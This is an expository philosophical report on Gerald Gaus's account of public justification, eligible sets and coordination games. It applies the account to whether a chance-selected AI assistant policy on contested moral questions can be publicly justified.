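# Whether an Arbitrary Selection Among Equally Justified AI Behavior Rules Is Publicly Justified

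## Public justification, the eligible set and arbitrary choice

Gerald Gaus (1952–2020) was an American political philosopher who worked on how people with deeply different values can live under common moral rules. He held that on many matters, several rules are acceptable to everyone, and impartial reasoning does not identify any of them as the best. A society may then come to adopt one of these rules by accident. Gaus argued that the rule is still publicly justified, meaning that every suitably idealized person subject to it has sufficient reason of her own to accept it. This report uses "the inheritance claim" for the view that a rule selected from the acceptable ones is publicly justified however it was selected.

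Gaus built his theory in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011) for rules that people hold one another to, such as rules about promises, property and privacy. An AI behavior rule is a standing instruction or trained norm that fixes how an AI system acts in a type of situation, such as when a user asks a chatbot for its opinion on abortion. A developer writes the rule and many people live with it, often when another rule would have been just as defensible. The AI examples in this section apply Gaus's method to these rules, which his theory was not built for.

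### Why a moral demand needs a justification

*Précis*, Gaus's 2013 summary of the book, starts from moral life as people know it, including blame and nagging. Gaus uses "social morality" to mean the shared rules that make cooperation possible. People invoke these rules to make demands on one another. When Ben tells Ana that she must keep a promise, he treats her conduct as his business and expects her to put her own plans aside. He is claiming a kind of authority over her, not giving advice that she can take or leave.

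But Ana and Ben are, by assumption, free and equal, and neither has a natural right to command the other. Ben doesn't gain that right by saying he is only telling Ana that morality requires her to keep the promise, because this is his own judgment of what morality requires, and she has a judgment too. If her obligation were simply to defer to his judgment, their morality would be authoritarian in Gaus's sense. Gaus takes his solution from Rousseau and Kant, which is that Ana can be under the authority of a rule and still be free if her own reason endorses the rule. Ben is then demanding something that, in her own judgment, she has reason to do.

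Gaus's second argument draws on P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment". Resentment and blame make sense only toward someone who could have reasoned her way to the rule she broke. If no decent reasoning from Ana's own values leads to the rule, Ben can still be annoyed with her or try to restrain her, but he can no longer treat her as someone who has let him down. Gaus concludes that people who blame each other in the ordinary way already accept a demand for justification. *Social Philosophy of Gerald Gaus*, an essay on his work as a whole, identifies its unifying theme as the idea that public justification preserves moral relations between persons under conditions that threaten them.

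The most disputable step is the one from "nobody has natural authority" to "everybody must have sufficient reason". A utilitarian can accept that Ana and Ben are equals and still hold that Ben's demand is legitimate whenever the rule behind it does the most good overall, even if Ana's own values give her no reason to accept it. Ganghof (2012), in *Does public reason require supermajoritarian democracy?*, lists several critics, including Thomas Christiano and Jonathan Quong, who reject a related premise, Gaus's presumption that coercion always needs a special justification. The inheritance claim is therefore conditional, and it has little to offer people who don't think that justification to each person matters.

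Gaus's official principle, quoted in Matthew Lister's 2011 review *The Order of Public Reason*, has more parts than the slogan. Under this principle, a moral demand based on a rule is authoritative only if each normal moral agent has sufficient reason to internalize the rule and to hold that it requires this kind of act in these circumstances. Moral agents must also generally conform to the rule, so a rule that nobody follows has no authority yet, however acceptable it would be.

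### Members of the Public

For Gaus, the reasons that count are those of Members of the Public, who are moderately idealized counterparts of real people. Each Member reasons well from her real counterpart's own values. If Gaus relied on people's actual opinions instead, a rule could fail because someone misread it or lost their temper. The verdicts of perfectly rational beings with complete information would have little to do with the people who must live under the rule. A Member is not behind a veil of ignorance, so she knows what her real counterpart cares about, although, as Lister reports, she also seeks to legislate impartially for all the other Members.

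It is hard to settle how much better the idealized person should reason than the real one. According to Baccarini's *Having a reason and distributive justice in The order of public reason*, a person has a reason when respectable reasoning would give her access to it. She lacks a reason she thinks she has if an easily accessible consideration would undermine it. So someone who rejects a rule because of a false rumor he could check in a minute has no reason against it, but he probably does have one if he rejects it because of a considered view that an expert might overturn after years of study.

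Each Member ranks proposals by her evaluative standards, which are her values, ends and beliefs. These can be nearly anything, so long as other Members can make sense of them as standards. Gaus places stricter conditions on the proposals. In Lister's account, a candidate rule must be general, and everyone must be able to know and understand it. It must help avoid conflict, and it must require something rather than merely recommend it. It must also be reversible, meaning that nobody's support may depend on knowing that she will be on the favored side. Finally, it must not threaten any Member's basic good, such as her bodily integrity or her control over the main decisions of her life. Applied to AI, these conditions would exclude a rule that an assistant argue for whatever its developer's political allies believe, so Members would never rank it.

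### Convergence and consensus

Theorists of public justification disagree about whether people must accept a rule for the same reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Justification* calls the two camps consensus and convergence. Consensus theorists require reasons that everyone shares, or at least reasons that everyone can assess by common standards. Convergence theorists let each person accept a rule for her own reasons. The entry gives the example of a trade between someone who has apples and wants bananas and someone who has bananas and wants apples. Both have reason to prefer the result, but their reasons differ. The entry's 2018 version adds that one trader might want the bananas for a religious ritual that makes no sense to the other, an atheist, and that this would not make the trade any worse.

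Consensus is the majority view, but Gaus favors convergence. An epigraph to his book *The Order of Public Reason* fits that view well. In it, Strawson remarks that we need not insist on the same answer for all but must insist on some answer for all.

Convergence views still limit which reasons count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy orders the possible tests by strictness. A reason is intelligible if others can see that it is a reason for the person who has it, given her standards. It is accessible if it counts as a reason for her by common standards, and shareable if it is a reason for everyone. Convergence theorists of Gaus's kind require only intelligibility. The same test applies to reasons for and against a rule, so on a convergence view a reason from one person's religion can block a rule that everybody else likes.

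### The eligible set, built on one case

Suppose that a user asks an AI assistant whether it is wrong to help a dying relative end his life. Its developer could give it any of four rules for contested moral questions:

- D: it sets out the main views and gives none of its own.
- A: it gives a view if the user asks for one, and marks that view as contestable.
- V: it volunteers a verdict.
- H: it refuses the subject.

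Another option is to have no rule on the matter. This no-rule baseline, written 0, leaves the assistant's behavior unpredictable. For relations between persons, Gaus calls the baseline "blameless liberty", a condition in which nobody has standing to demand anything of anyone on the matter.

Three Members of the Public rank the options. Ana is devout and believes that each person must answer to God for her own moral judgments. She sees an unrequested verdict from a machine that millions consult as a steady pressure on conscience. She would prefer an erratic assistant, which at least pushes nobody in one direction for long. Ben wants answers. He thinks an adviser who withholds a conclusion is wasting his time, but he can plan around even a flat refusal. Chi runs a telephone line for people who care for sick relatives, and she has to tell her volunteers what the assistant will do. She likes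 balance, but she ranks every rule above having no rule.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | D | A | H | 0 | V |
| Ben | V | A | D | H | 0 |
| Chi | D | A | H | V | 0 |

The first step compares each rule with 0, the option of having no rule. Ana ranks V below 0, and her reason for doing so is a defeater. One defeater is enough to make V ineligible, even though Ben likes V best and Chi finds it acceptable. *Public justification, gender, and the family* (Kugelberg and Kugelberg, 2022) quotes Gaus's ground for this, which is that a rule is ineligible when "at least one free and equal person" lacks reason to endorse its authority. D, A and H remain eligible because all three people rank each of them above 0.

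The second step eliminates any surviving rule that everyone ranks below the same alternative. Economists call such a rule Pareto dominated. Ana, Ben and Chi all prefer D to H, so H is eliminated. The rationale is that it would be collectively irrational to live under H when nobody would object to exchanging it for D. Ana and Chi disagree with Ben about whether D is better than A, so both of those rules remain. They form the eligible set, {D, A}, which Gaus calls in full the "optimal eligible set".

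A rule x is in the set if every Member ranks x above 0 and there is no rule y that every Member ranks above x. The one-line definition in Gaus's summary mentions only the first condition, and on a strict reading it would leave H in the set. The longer accounts include both conditions.

Ganghof takes the dominance step first and Kugelberg and Kugelberg take the baseline step first, but the result is the same. The order could matter only if everyone ranked some rule y above a rule x and y was itself ineligible. But if y is ineligible, somebody ranks the baseline, 0, above y. That person also ranks y above x, so she ranks 0 above x, and x is ineligible too.

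Small changes in the rankings can change the eligible set a good deal. If Ben preferred D to A, everyone would, and only D would remain, so there would be nothing to choose at random. If Ana ranked 0 first, the set would be empty and no rule on contested moral questions would be justified. The dispute between consensus and convergence also affects the set. Ana's defeater rests on her faith, so a consensus theorist might refuse to count it. If her remaining reasons put V even slightly above 0, V would return to the set, because it is Ben's first choice and so no option can rank above it for everyone. The content of the baseline matters at least as much. Kugelberg and Kugelberg object that when life without any rule is bad enough, badly unfair rules pass the test. This objection is part of the wider dispute over baselines.

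### What "equally justified" means

Gaus would say that D and A are equally justified. In *On two critics of justificatory liberalism* (2010), he wrote that eligible proposals "possess precisely the same degree of public justification", a phrase Ganghof quotes. This sounds odd at first, because two out of three people prefer D.

This is less odd given that the test is a yes-or-no question about each person: does she have sufficient reason to accept this rule over having none? For both D and A, the answer is yes for all three people. Both rules also pass the dominance test, because neither ranks below the other in every ranking. There is no third test that could favor D. In the vocabulary of Gaus's 1996 book *Justificatory Liberalism*, the proposals in the set are undefeated, because nobody has sufficient reason to reject them, and also unvictorious, because none has prevailed over its rivals.

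Majority rule would select D over A by two to one. Another procedure would protect the worst-placed person by choosing the rule whose lowest position in anyone's ranking is highest. That would select A, which everyone ranks second, because Ben ranks D third. A defender of D could reply that Ben ranks it third only because he put V first, and V has already been eliminated. Without V, D and A have the same lowest position. Reasonable people could continue to disagree about this, and according to Lister, Gaus thinks that Members of the Public will disagree about procedures for choosing within the set much as they disagree about the rules. They could still select a rule by majority vote, but Gaus denies that the vote would reveal which rule was already better justified. Ben, who is outnumbered, would have no less reason to prefer A than he had before the vote.

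Two rules can be equally justified even if nobody thinks they are equally good. In the example, Ana and Ben each care which rule is chosen, and Chi cares a little. The three of them together don't regard D and A as equally good either, as a small change to the example shows. Let D+ be the same as D, except that the assistant also links to a good source for each view, and suppose that all three people find this a slight improvement. Everyone then ranks D+ above D, so D drops out of the eligible set. If D and A had been equally good from an impartial standpoint, D+ should now be better than A. But Ben still prefers A to D+, so the set becomes {D+, A}, and A is as eligible as before.

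Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), used a very similar pattern as the mark of incomparability. On his account, two options are incomparable if neither is better and an improvement to one of them need not make it better than the other. D and A are not incomparable for any individual in the example. If they were incomparable for Ana, she would be unable to rank them, as someone might be unable to rank a career in law against a career in music, but she ranks them without trouble. (Gaus does discuss people with incomplete rankings, but the example leaves them out.) The ranking is incomplete only when it is made on behalf of all three people and contains nothing but their unanimous preferences. Such a ranking puts D above H and does not order D and A.

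D and A are therefore equal in status, in the way that two licensed drivers are equally licensed even if one drives better. Each rule meets the requirements to be a candidate for authority over Ana, Ben and Chi, but the three disagree about whether one rule is better than the other.

The equality between D and A also holds only while both are proposals. In a passage that Kugelberg and Kugelberg quote, Gaus says that an existing rule from the set is publicly justified "just because it is the existing rule", and in another he calls the chosen one "a uniquely justified rule". If people come to live by D, then D meets the condition about general conformity and A does not. On Gaus's view, D then has an authority that A lacks, for a reason unrelated to the merits of either rule. His coordination argument is meant to explain why conformity alone should give Ben a reason to go along with D, and it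 relies on the value to each person of following the rule that others follow.

### Four senses of "arbitrary"

Someone who calls such an outcome arbitrary could be making any of at least four different complaints, and one can apply to a rule even if the others don't.

In the mildest sense, a choice of rule is arbitrary if another rule would have served as well. In *Convention* (1969), the American philosopher David Lewis held that a regularity in behavior is a convention only if there was an alternative that people would also have had reason to follow had others followed it. The standard example is which side of the road to drive on. Swedes drove on the left until September 1967 and on the right afterwards, and drivers in both periods had an excellent reason to keep to the side they did. Calling a rule arbitrary in this sense is not a criticism of it. The choice between D and A is also only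 partly like this example, since hardly anyone cares which side of the road the law assigns, whereas Ben would deny that D serves as well as A. Gaus accordingly models the choice within the eligible set as an impure coordination game, in which everyone wants to end up on a common rule but people differ about which.

Objecting to how a rule came about is a different complaint. Suppose a developer intends to ship its assistant with H, but an engineer loads an old settings file by mistake and the assistant follows D instead. Users get used to D, and it stays. D was adopted by chance, but Ana, Ben and Chi all consider it better than H, so there are good reasons for it, even though those reasons don't explain how it came about. Lister describes Gaus as holding that the causes of a society's morality may be largely "morally arbitrary" and that the morality may still bind its members.

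A choice made deliberately rather than by chance can still be arbitrary, in the sense that no impartial reason favors the chosen rule over the alternative. A committee might study D and A for a year, consult widely, vote for D and publish its reasons. Those reasons, like Ana's, would come from within some people's evaluative standards, and Ben's standards supply reasons for A. Gaus argues in *The Demands of Impartiality and the Evolution of Morality* that this is normal in a society with many different values, where rational reflection can narrow the options but the actual interactions of good-willed people have to settle the choice among those that remain.

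The fourth complaint concerns power. Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher who revived the republican idea of freedom as the absence of domination, holds in *Republicanism* (1997) that power over others is arbitrary when its holder can interfere at will and nothing forces her to track the interests of the people affected. His central example is a slave whose kindly master happens never to interfere. The slave is still unfree, because the master could. Suppose one executive can replace an AI system's rule D with V tonight, and no user, regulator or board can overrule her. She keeps D after careful thought, for reasons that Ana would applaud. Her choice is not accidental, and nobody is worse off today than under a rule chosen by a fair vote, but her power is still arbitrary in Pettit's sense. A public lottery between D and A would be the reverse case, because chance would decide the result and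 nobody would have power over it.

Confusing these senses of "arbitrary" can make an objection to an AI rule look stronger than it is. "They could just as well have picked the other one" is true of every rule in an eligible set with two members, including whichever rule the objector prefers. Each rule also lacks an impartial reason for choosing it over the other. Someone who accepts Gaus's construction has already accepted both points. An objection to D that doesn't apply equally to A must therefore have a different basis, and the obvious candidates are the accidental cause and the unchecked chooser.

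Gaus thinks that chance in the selection does no harm if the rule is in the eligible set. His theory is less clear about a rule selected by an unchecked chooser. He mostly has in mind a process in which very many people adjust to one another, so that no one chooses for the rest. With an AI behavior rule, somebody usually did choose, or could have. Critics of such choices say there is a legitimacy gap when a rule is acceptable to everyone but nobody with the standing to choose it chose it.

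Suppose D and A are both eligible, and a stray settings file or one executive's preference put D in force in an assistant that Ana, Ben and Chi all use. All three have sufficient reason to prefer D to no rule, though Ben would rather have had A. If the inheritance claim is true of AI behavior rules, D is publicly justified to Ben as fully as any rule could be, and its origin gives him no ground for rejecting it. If the claim is false, then either D's origin undermines the justification it would otherwise have had, or a rule needs more than acceptability to everyone to be publicly justified.

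## Gaus's argument that chance can settle which rule is justified

Before Gaus came to think that chance could choose a rule from the eligible set, he gave that choice to an umpire, in *Justificatory Liberalism* (1996). He started from what he called nested inconclusiveness. Reasoning can conclusively justify a broad principle, such as a right to privacy, but the principle is too vague to settle whether Ben may post a photograph of Ana at a party. Several readings of the right survive criticism and none defeats the others. People who live together still need an answer, so they hand the question to a procedure, as players hand a disputed point to a referee. Barrett, Gjesdal and colleagues report in *Jerry Gaus*, an essay on his work by former students and colleagues, that he read Hobbes in the same spirit. He spent less time on the chapter about the war of all against all than on an earlier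 one, where Hobbes says that people whose reasoning conflicts must agree to accept the reasoning of a judge.

In 1996, Gaus gave the role of umpire to constitutional democracy, which could choose only among options in the eligible set. But an umpire has authority only if people have reason to accept it, so Gaus had to hold that they could conclusively justify the procedure itself. Ganghof questions this. If people can't agree on how a vague principle applies to a dispute about photographs, they may not agree on a specific procedure for resolving the dispute either. Their disagreement about rules would then recur as a disagreement about procedures, with one person favoring simple majorities and another wanting judges to have the last word.

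Gaus later dropped the requirement. *The Demands of Impartiality and the Evolution of Morality* argues against Kantians who think that respect for free and equal people requires every moral demand to be uniquely justified from the impartial perspective. Gaus concludes that because impartial reflection only narrows the options, these Kantians have to accept much of an evolutionary view of ethics. He makes the argument more fully in chapter VII of *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), *Moral Equilibrium and Moral Freedom*, which opens with quotations from the economist F. A. Hayek and from Kurt Baier, who taught Gaus. Hayek objects to the belief that only outside forces can create order, since an equilibrium can also form from within. Baier contrasts law, which officials make and everyone else is merely subject to, with morality, which the members of a society make jointly.

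Another problem with the umpire, as Baier's contrast suggests, is that much of social morality never comes before one. For example, no parliament has voted on how long a friend may keep a borrowed book. Gaus came to see democratic lawmaking as only one way to choose from the eligible set, a change that Barrett and colleagues describe as Kant and Rawls having to "join forces with Hume and Hayek".

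### Two people and two rules

Gaus says in the *Précis* that chapter VII uses a game to show how people can converge on one eligible rule "without justifying any selection procedure". The simplest version has two players.

Suppose Ana and Ben need a rule about photographs. Under M1, people ask before posting a picture of someone. Under M2, people post without asking and take a picture down if the person in it objects. Ana prefers M1 and Ben prefers M2, but each would accept either rule over having none. The illustrative numbers below show how well each outcome does by each person's own evaluative standards.

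| | Ben follows M1 | Ben follows M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana follows M1 | Ana 3, Ben 2 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |
| Ana follows M2 | Ana 0, Ben 0 | Ana 2, Ben 3 |

The zeros stand for the cases where the two follow different rules. If Ana follows M1 and Ben follows M2, she resents pictures he thought he was free to post, and he sees no basis for her complaint. They share no rule that either can hold the other to.

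If both follow M2, Ana would prefer that they both follow M1, but switching alone would lower her payoff from 2 to 0. Ben has no reason to switch either. The same holds, with the roles exchanged, if both follow M1. Both of these outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own conduct. Because Ana and Ben prefer different equilibria, this is an impure coordination game.

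Ana can still think that M1 is the better rule because it shows more respect for people, and she can try to persuade Ben of this. Her reason for following M2 comes from her own standards, which give 2 to sharing M2 and 0 to following M1 alone. So when Ben demands that she follow M2, he is appealing to a reason she already has. Gaus thinks this makes the demand compatible with her freedom.

The table does not indicate which equilibrium Ana and Ben will reach, but it does show how much they lose by leaving the matter open. If each chose at random, in the proportions that leave neither with a better strategy, each would follow their own favorite rule three times out of five. They would match only 48 percent of the time and average 1.2 each, which is less than the 2 that each gets when both follow the other's favorite.

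### Nine people and one coin

A large society can't talk until it settles on a rule, as two people can, so Gaus uses a bigger game in which nine people choose between M1 and M2 over several rounds. The letters A to I now stand for these people.

Each person assigns a value to each rule. Her total for a round is the value of the rule she follows multiplied by the number of other people who follow it. For example, H values M1 at 9 and M2 at 3, so she gets 27 if she and three others follow M1. The final totals in the table and the comparisons below are calculated from Gaus's numbers, but he does not state them himself.

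| Person | Value of M1 | Value of M2 | Total in round one | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 36 | 72 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 32 | 64 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 28 | 56 |
| E | 6 | 6 | 24 | 48 |
| F | 7 | 5 | 21 | 40 |
| G | 8 | 4 | 24 | 32 |
| H | 9 | 3 | 27 | 24 |
| I | 10 | 2 | 30 | 16 |

In round one nobody knows what the others will do, so each follows her favorite. A, B, C and D choose M2. F, G, H and I choose M1. E values the rules equally and tosses a coin, which lands on M2. Five people now follow M2 and four follow M1.

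Each person then looks at what the others did and asks which rule would serve her better. F has three companions on M1, which gives her 7 × 3 = 21. Joining the five people on M2 would give her 5 × 5 = 25, so she switches. G stays with M1 for now, because it still gives her 24 and M2 would give her 20.

After F leaves, G has only two companions on M1, so M1 is worth 8 × 2 = 16 to her, while M2, with its six followers, is worth 4 × 6 = 24. G therefore switches too. Before she does, H is indifferent, at 18 either way, and M1 is still better for I. After she switches, M1 is worth 9 to H and M2 is worth 21, while for I the values are 10 and 14, so both of them leave. All nine people now follow M2, and nobody has a reason to go back, not even I, who would get nothing from following M1 alone.

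This happens through increasing returns, meaning that each person's reason to follow a rule grows as more people follow it. F's move gives G a reason to move, and G's move does the same for H and I. The process is also path dependent, meaning that its end point depends on early or accidental events. If the coin had landed on M1, D would have faced the choice that F faced, 25 against 21, and switched to M1. C would have followed, then B and A. Everyone would have ended up on M1, with I at 80 and A at 16. E's choice determines the rule for the other eight, although E gets 48 in both cases and so has no stake in it.

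An impartial observer would struggle to call either result better. The nine totals add up to 432 whether M1 or M2 is universal, and the worst-off person gets 16 either way. Gaus doesn't rest his case on this symmetry, since he denies that an impartial standpoint would give people a common way to weigh A's gains against I's losses. The symmetry is still useful because it removes the suspicion that the coin toss happened to select a better rule.

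The table also shows that two of the nine people lose when the divided society converges. H falls from 27 in round one to 24, and I falls from 30 to 16. They finish on M2 because the others whoshared their earlier rule abandoned it. By then I has an excellent reason to follow M2, since she would otherwise get 0, but other people's moves created that reason, and she had no cause to welcome those moves. So the game supports the claim that each person does better with a shared rule than alone with her favorite, but not the stronger claim that everyone gains when a divided society converges.

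Gaus himself warns that the model's decision rule is crude, since people react to the last round and don't look ahead. A more farsighted H might have seen the exodus coming and tried to keep F on M1. Gaus also warns that convergence is not guaranteed and that some populations stay split. For example, if F gave M2 a 4 instead of a 5, she would compare 20 with 21 and stay where she was. G, H and I would stay as well, and the five-to-four division would last for as long as E, who is indifferent at that point, kept to the rule the coin gave her. The game therefore shows that people can arrive at a common rule without anyone choosing it for them, but not how often they will.

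### The argument in six steps

With the games in hand, Gaus's argument can take a numbered form. The numbering and most of the wording are a reconstruction.

1. The rule is in the eligible set, so everyone ranks it above having no rule.
2. No impartial standpoint ranks the rules in the set against one another.
3. Each person has more reason to follow an eligible rule that others share than a favorite that nobody shares.
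4. People converge on one rule in the set.
5. So each person has sufficient reason, by her own evaluative standards, to follow that rule.
6. How people converged on it does not matter.

Step 1 prevents the argument from justifying every stable custom. Many cruel arrangements are equilibria in the thin sense that anyone who defied them alone would suffer for it, and Gaus himself writes of societies getting stuck at oppressive conventions. *Moral Equilibria* (Cato Unbound, 2011), his reply to three critics, explains how his kind of equilibrium differs. He calls a justified morality among free and equal people "a sort of Nash equilibrium", but in it each person chooses whether to take up the moral attitude to a rule, with its guilt and resentment, and not just whether to obey. If a rule falls below someone's baseline, her best response to other people's moral conduct is some other attitude,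 perhaps prudence. She obeys to avoid trouble, but she doesn't hold herself or anyone else to the rule. A person under an oppressive caste system may be in this position, and her obedience is no evidence that the system has any authority over her.

Gaus considers a Complete Alien, who has no sufficient reason to endorse any of a society's moral practices. The Alien can't veto the rules that other people share, but only block his own inclusion in the practice, and with it their claim to moral authority over him. They may still protect themselves from him, though Gaus regards the lack of any common morality with such a person as a great tragedy. "Everyone" in step 1 therefore means everyone who takes part in the practice, so the condition is weaker than it first appears.

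Step 2 rules out I's claim that society converged on the wrong rule. Without it, she could grant that M2 is acceptable and that everybody follows it, but still say that M1 was the correct answer and that people owe it to her to change. Richard Arneson, one of the three critics in the exchange, rejects the assumption behind this step. According to Cato Unbound, he thinks that fully rational and fully informed people would inevitably agree. If so, the eligible set would shrink to one rule once people reasoned well enough, leaving nothing for chance to settle. Gaus replies that it is "hopelessly utopian" to expect philosophy to identify a uniquely acceptable equilibrium. Arneson could be right about perfect reasoners without refuting the argument, because Members of the Public are only moderately idealized. Ana and Ben could not reach an answer that depended on unlimited information.

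The argument depends heavily on step 3. The two-person game built it in through the zeros, and the nine-person game through the multiplication, which makes a rule with no other followers worthless however good it is. That is plausible for rules that people use to make demands on one another. If nobody else recognizes M1, Ana can't rely on it or complain when Ben breaks it. It is less plausible for someone who treats M1 as a matter of conscience and would ask before posting a picture even if everyone laughed at her. She might put a high value on following M1 alone. A shared M2 could still be better for her than no rule, so M2 would remain eligible, but she might have more reason to keep to M1.

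In *On Theorizing about Public Reason*, Gaus (2013) uses a distinction between acceptability and optimality to defend letting chance settle which rule is justified. He asks an autonomous person to look at the rule that people have collectively arrived at and judge whether she can endorse it, given her own convictions. Many philosophers assume instead that she works out what morality requires and holds others to her answer. Gaus thinks that a mature person who values living with others under moral rules won't reject a rule merely because it isn't the one she would have designed. He allows that the rule must not conflict too deeply with her convictions, which leaves open how deep is too deep. A person with strict convictions may put many more rules below her baseline than Gaus expects, which would leave fewer eligible rules to choose from by chance.

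Steps 1, 3 and 4 together give step 5. Person I has reason to accept M2 over no rule, she has more reason to follow a shared M2 than a solitary M1, and M2 is the shared rule. These facts concern only what she values now and what other people do now, so Gaus can add step 6, the inheritance claim. Her reasons would be the same whether a coin toss, a famous example or long imitation of neighbors had brought people to M2. According to Ganghof, Gaus holds that the norm has authority even if the historical process that selected it could not be publicly justified.

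Step 6 needs one qualification. If I's own standards gave weight to how rules came about, she would see a difference between two societies with the same rule but different histories, and the history could affect whether M2 is eligible at all. Ganghof raises this possibility for rules that powerful people forced on others. A coin toss is the easier case, since most people who lose one don't think anybody wronged them.

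### From candidate to rule

In Gaus's view, being in the eligible set makes a rule a candidate, and the rule gains authority only when people actually converge on it. "Inheritance" is therefore not quite the right word, because it suggests that M2 was already fully justified as a proposal and kept that justification after the coin landed.

He spells this out in the 2013 essay, which gives three conditions for a moral duty to exist in a society at a given time. There must be an actual social rule that imposes the duty, the rule must have the features of a moral rule, such as generality and publicity, and all members of the society must be able to endorse it. On the morning of round one, M1 and M2 can both satisfy the second and third conditions, but neither satisfies the first, so nobody has a duty to ask before posting a picture or to take one down.

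Gaus calls an endorsable rule that no society has adopted a blueprint. Even if a blueprint is excellent, people can't yet live by it, because they generally don't know of it and can't expect others to act on it. They also can't be sure how it would work in practice, since, as Gaus notes, citing Hayek, a written rule always leaves out much of how people will actually apply it. Gaus also argues that treating every endorsable proposal as already binding would lead to a contradiction, because M1 and M2 would both bind, and Ben would have both a duty to ask Ana first and a permission not to.

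Before people converge on a rule, they still have a moral principle, in Gaus's special sense of the term. The principle is that there ought to be some rule on the matter and that they should work toward one. He treats human rights the same way. A society with no rule to protect a basic human right is morally defective, and its members ought to create one, but the right can't guide anyone's expectations until they do. So the nine people aren't free to leave photographs unregulated forever. They have reason to bring about M1 or M2, though the principle doesn't determine which.

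The philosopher Giulia Bistagnino finds the combination puzzling. If a rule is moral because it passes a test, she argues, it shouldn't matter whether a society happens to follow it. And if a rule counts because a society follows it, it is unclear what makes it moral. She thinks Gaus would need a philosophy of history on which social progress is also moral progress. Gaus answers that she treats two separate conditions as one. The first is that a rule is an actual social rule with the form of a moral rule, and the second is that everyone can endorse it. Only rules that meet both conditions are binding. Convergence by itself doesn't make a rule good, so Gaus has to believe only that people sometimes converge on rules they can all endorse, not that history tends toward good rules.

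Gaus's answer rebuts the charge of inconsistency, but it won't satisfy a philosopher who thinks that true moral duties never depend on social practice in any important way, a conviction Gaus openly rejects. Such a philosopher could still accept much of the result. Gaus observes that even the most orthodox moralists allow a duty to drive on the right in France and on the left in Britain. They explain it by a deeper duty not to endanger others, which takes a different form under each convention. They could likewise say that a standing duty to respect people's privacy takes the form of M2 wherever people have settled on M2. On this account, too, a coin toss could settle what Ben owes Ana. The two views differ over whether Ben owes her anything definite before people have settled on a rule, and over whether the deeper duty needs everyone's endorsement.

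The distinction between candidate and rule also limits what I can say after she has lost. She is right that M1 was as eligible as M2 in round one. But she can't excuse herself from M2 on the ground that M1 is equally justified, because that equality held only while both were proposals. She can still campaign for M1, and if enough people switched to it, authority would pass from M2 to M1 without any change in the content of either rule. Because the three conditions refer to a particular time, a rule's authority lasts only as long as people maintain the practice and can still endorse it.

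In this account, chance can determine whether people live under D or A. It can't make V legitimate, the rule from the earlier example under which an AI assistant volunteers moral verdicts, because Ana's defeater kept V from becoming a candidate. Gaus didn't discuss AI systems, but if his argument extends to them, D and A are both blueprints as long as no assistant in use follows either.

### What Gaus kept and what he came to doubt

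Ganghof reports that Gaus soon extended his 2011 argument from everyday morality to political systems. Several kinds of democracy are acceptable, people reasonably rank them differently, and which one a country ends up with depends on its history. In a 2012 essay, Gaus describes the outcome as "an ongoing social choice" that people keep reaffirming through their own conduct. Ganghof doubts that this fits constitutions, which political elites bargain over under rules that can block a change most citizens want. Any player in the nine-person game can switch rules by herself in the next round, but a citizen who dislikes her country's second chamber has no similar option.

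Gaus (2011), in *A Tale of Two Sets*, keeps the idea of equilibrium but examines more closely the people whose endorsement counts. Besides reasoning well and being good-willed, these idealized people "bracket" (set aside) certain reasons, including their reasons to ignore their own sense of justice. This matters for step 4, since real people still have the bracketed reasons when they decide what to do. Suppose Ben earns money from candid photographs and would gain by ignoring M1 whenever nobody is looking. His idealized counterpart brackets this temptation, so it can't make M1 ineligible, but the real Ben may give in to it. If enough people do the same, M1 could pass the test of public justification and still fail to last as a rule.

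Barrett and colleagues write that by the end of his career Gaus worried that even *The Order of Public Reason* did not make enough room for moral diversity. He had already said in that book that people disagree about which rules are best, but they also disagree about how much it matters to live under shared rules and about whom they want to share them with. In the essay "Self-Organizing Moral Systems" and his last book, *The Open Society and Its Complexities*, he studied when people who differ in all these ways would converge on publicly justified rules, and when they would polarize or split apart.

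The nine-person game shows why this was a serious change. Its formula has everyone count every other person equally. Suppose instead that persons H and I care only about sharing a rule with each other. A to G still converge on M2, but H gets 9 from M1 as long as I stays there and nothing from moving to M2. The same is true of I, with a payoff of 10. Neither moves, so seven people settle on M2 and two on M1. Step 3 is now false of H and I if "others" means everyone else, because the number of people on M2 gives them no reason to join. The seven can hold one another to M2, but under Gaus's argument they have no authority to hold H and I to it.

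Barrett and colleagues describe Gaus's late view as justification from the bottom up, with real individuals organizing themselves around publicly justified rules. Gaus kept the claim that a rule can bind people who didn't choose it and would have preferred another. His earlier argument assumed that everyone wants to share a rule with everyone else, but the late view treats this desire as another way in which people differ.

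## Whether an AI rule can be known to be acceptable to everyone

By Gaus's argument, an accident can give D authority only if everyone ranks D above having no rule. Gaus could stipulate that the rules in his examples met this condition, but a developer whose assistant has hundreds of millions of users can't, so it matters whether any AI behavior rule is acceptable to all of them and whether anyone could find out. The philosophers in this debate write about laws and moral rules, and the applications to AI here extend their arguments.

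### What "no rule" means for a machine

In Gaus's theory, where there is no rule, a person is free to do as she thinks best. Iverson's (2013) master's thesis, *Gaussean Equality*, gives the example of Harrison, who thinks Don shouldn't drink while grading exams. Unless Harrison can offer a reason that a moderately idealized Don would accept, Don can carry on without having to defend the habit to him. The burden is on Harrison because only he is claiming authority over someone else.

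Neither an AI assistant nor its users can fall back on such a liberty. If the developer writes no rule about assisted dying, the assistant still answers the question in a way that depends on its training and the user's phrasing, so the decision doesn't return to Ana or Ben. Applying Gaus's test to the four rules therefore requires choosing something to compare them with, and there are at least three possibilities.

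One possible baseline is having no assistant at all. Suppose Ana relies on the assistant to translate letters from her mother's doctors. She dislikes V, under which the assistant volunteers moral verdicts, but would put up with it to keep the translations. If Ben and Chi also value the assistant enough to accept any of the four rules, nobody ranks any rule below the baseline. H, the refusal to discuss the subject, is still ineligible because everyone prefers D, but V, Ben's favorite, is now eligible.

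This seems wrong, because V passes only because of the translations. Andrew Lister (not the Matthew Lister who reviewed Gaus's book) describes the same problem with laws in *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?* (2011). Suppose that some reasonable citizens reject public funding for high culture. If the government bundles the funding with the protection of property and asks people to choose between both and neither, everyone will accept the bundle. Andrew Lister objects that the funding passes only because it is bundled with property protection. The fair comparison holds the protection of property constant and asks whether people accept the funding. By the same reasoning, a fair test of V would hold the assistant constant and ask whether people accept V.

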